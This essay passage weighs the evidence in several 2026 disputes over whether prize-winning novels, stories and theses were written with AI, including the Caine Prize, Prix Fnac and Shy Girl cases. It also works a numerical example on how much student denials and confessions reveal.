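In October 2026, *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had marked almost all of "The Blue Fighter" as AI-generated. The story had won that year's Caine Prize for African Writing, and its author, Simbarashe Kundizeza, denied using AI. According to the statement on the prize's *Press* page, the organisers interviewed him, the judges and the story's first publisher. An independent forensic investigator examined the metadata of four drafts, which represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The organisers found no evidence of generative AI and let the award stand.

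That is good evidence that the accusation was wrong, but not proof. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, points out in 凤凰网科技's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a WIRED article, that a person can type out AI text word by word or have a program imitate typing. His company has an interest in the question, but the point also applies to its rivals' tools. To fool the Caine Prize, though, a writer would have had to fake the drafts convincingly enough to pass both the investigator's checks and the interviews.

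Another case had the opposite outcome. Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir* won the 2026 Prix du roman Fnac, a French literary prize. Orélien had repeatedly assured his Quebec publisher, Boréal, that he had never used AI to create it (La Télé, 2026, *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur*). On 21 October, Boréal dropped him and announced that AI had played a part in the writing. The evidence was traces of AI in the metadata of his working files (Fabris, 2026, *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman*). The same day, Orélien admitted using AI for "research" (Bossa, 2026, *Thélyson Orélien admet avoir utilisé l'IA pour ses recherches*).

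So the detector was probably wrong about Kundizeza, while the Fnac jury gave a prize to a novel written with some help from AI. How much help is still unclear. The online list *Award-Winning AI Literature* notes that Boréal didn't know, and metadata can show that somebody used an AI tool but not which sentences it wrote.

Invented references are also stronger evidence than style, because anyone can check whether a source exists. Ali's *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* reports that a Dubai court cited them when it upheld a master's student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis. But a court may be deciding something other than who wrote the text. The Netherlands' highest administrative court cleared one student of fraud even though the thesis contained AI hallucinations, and ruled against two others (compared in Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud,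 highest court rules*, 2026).

### Denials and confessions

A student's denial hardly changes the odds that they used AI. Suppose 95% of innocent students and 80% of guilty ones deny using it, and the rest confess. A denial would then lower the chance of guilt in the classroom example only from 72% to 68%.

A confession under pressure is weaker evidence than it seems. An innocent student might confess because the school offers a lighter penalty, or because she doesn't expect anyone to believe her. In the same invented example, 20% of guilty students and 5% of innocent students confess, so a confession raises the chance of guilt to 91%, which is still below the teacher's threshold. A saved chat containing the essay's paragraphs would be far better evidence.

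A writer can truthfully deny using AI even when the text contains AI writing. In March 2026, the publisher Hachette cancelled the US release of the horror novel *Shy Girl*. The detector Pangram attributed about 78% of the novel to AI. According to 凤凰网科技, the novel's author, Mia Ballard, denied writing with AI but said that an editor had used it to revise an earlier version. If so, her denial could be true and Pangram's result could still be partly right.

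Other cases are never resolved. Jerry Falade's first crime novel had reportedly drawn an offer of more than two million dollars when his agents withdrew it because people who had read the manuscript said it looked AI-generated. Falade denies using AI. Illingworth explains in *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (2026) that the agents could no longer establish how he had written the book. The lost deal doesn't show that the suspicious readers were right, so none of them should count the case as a correct detection.
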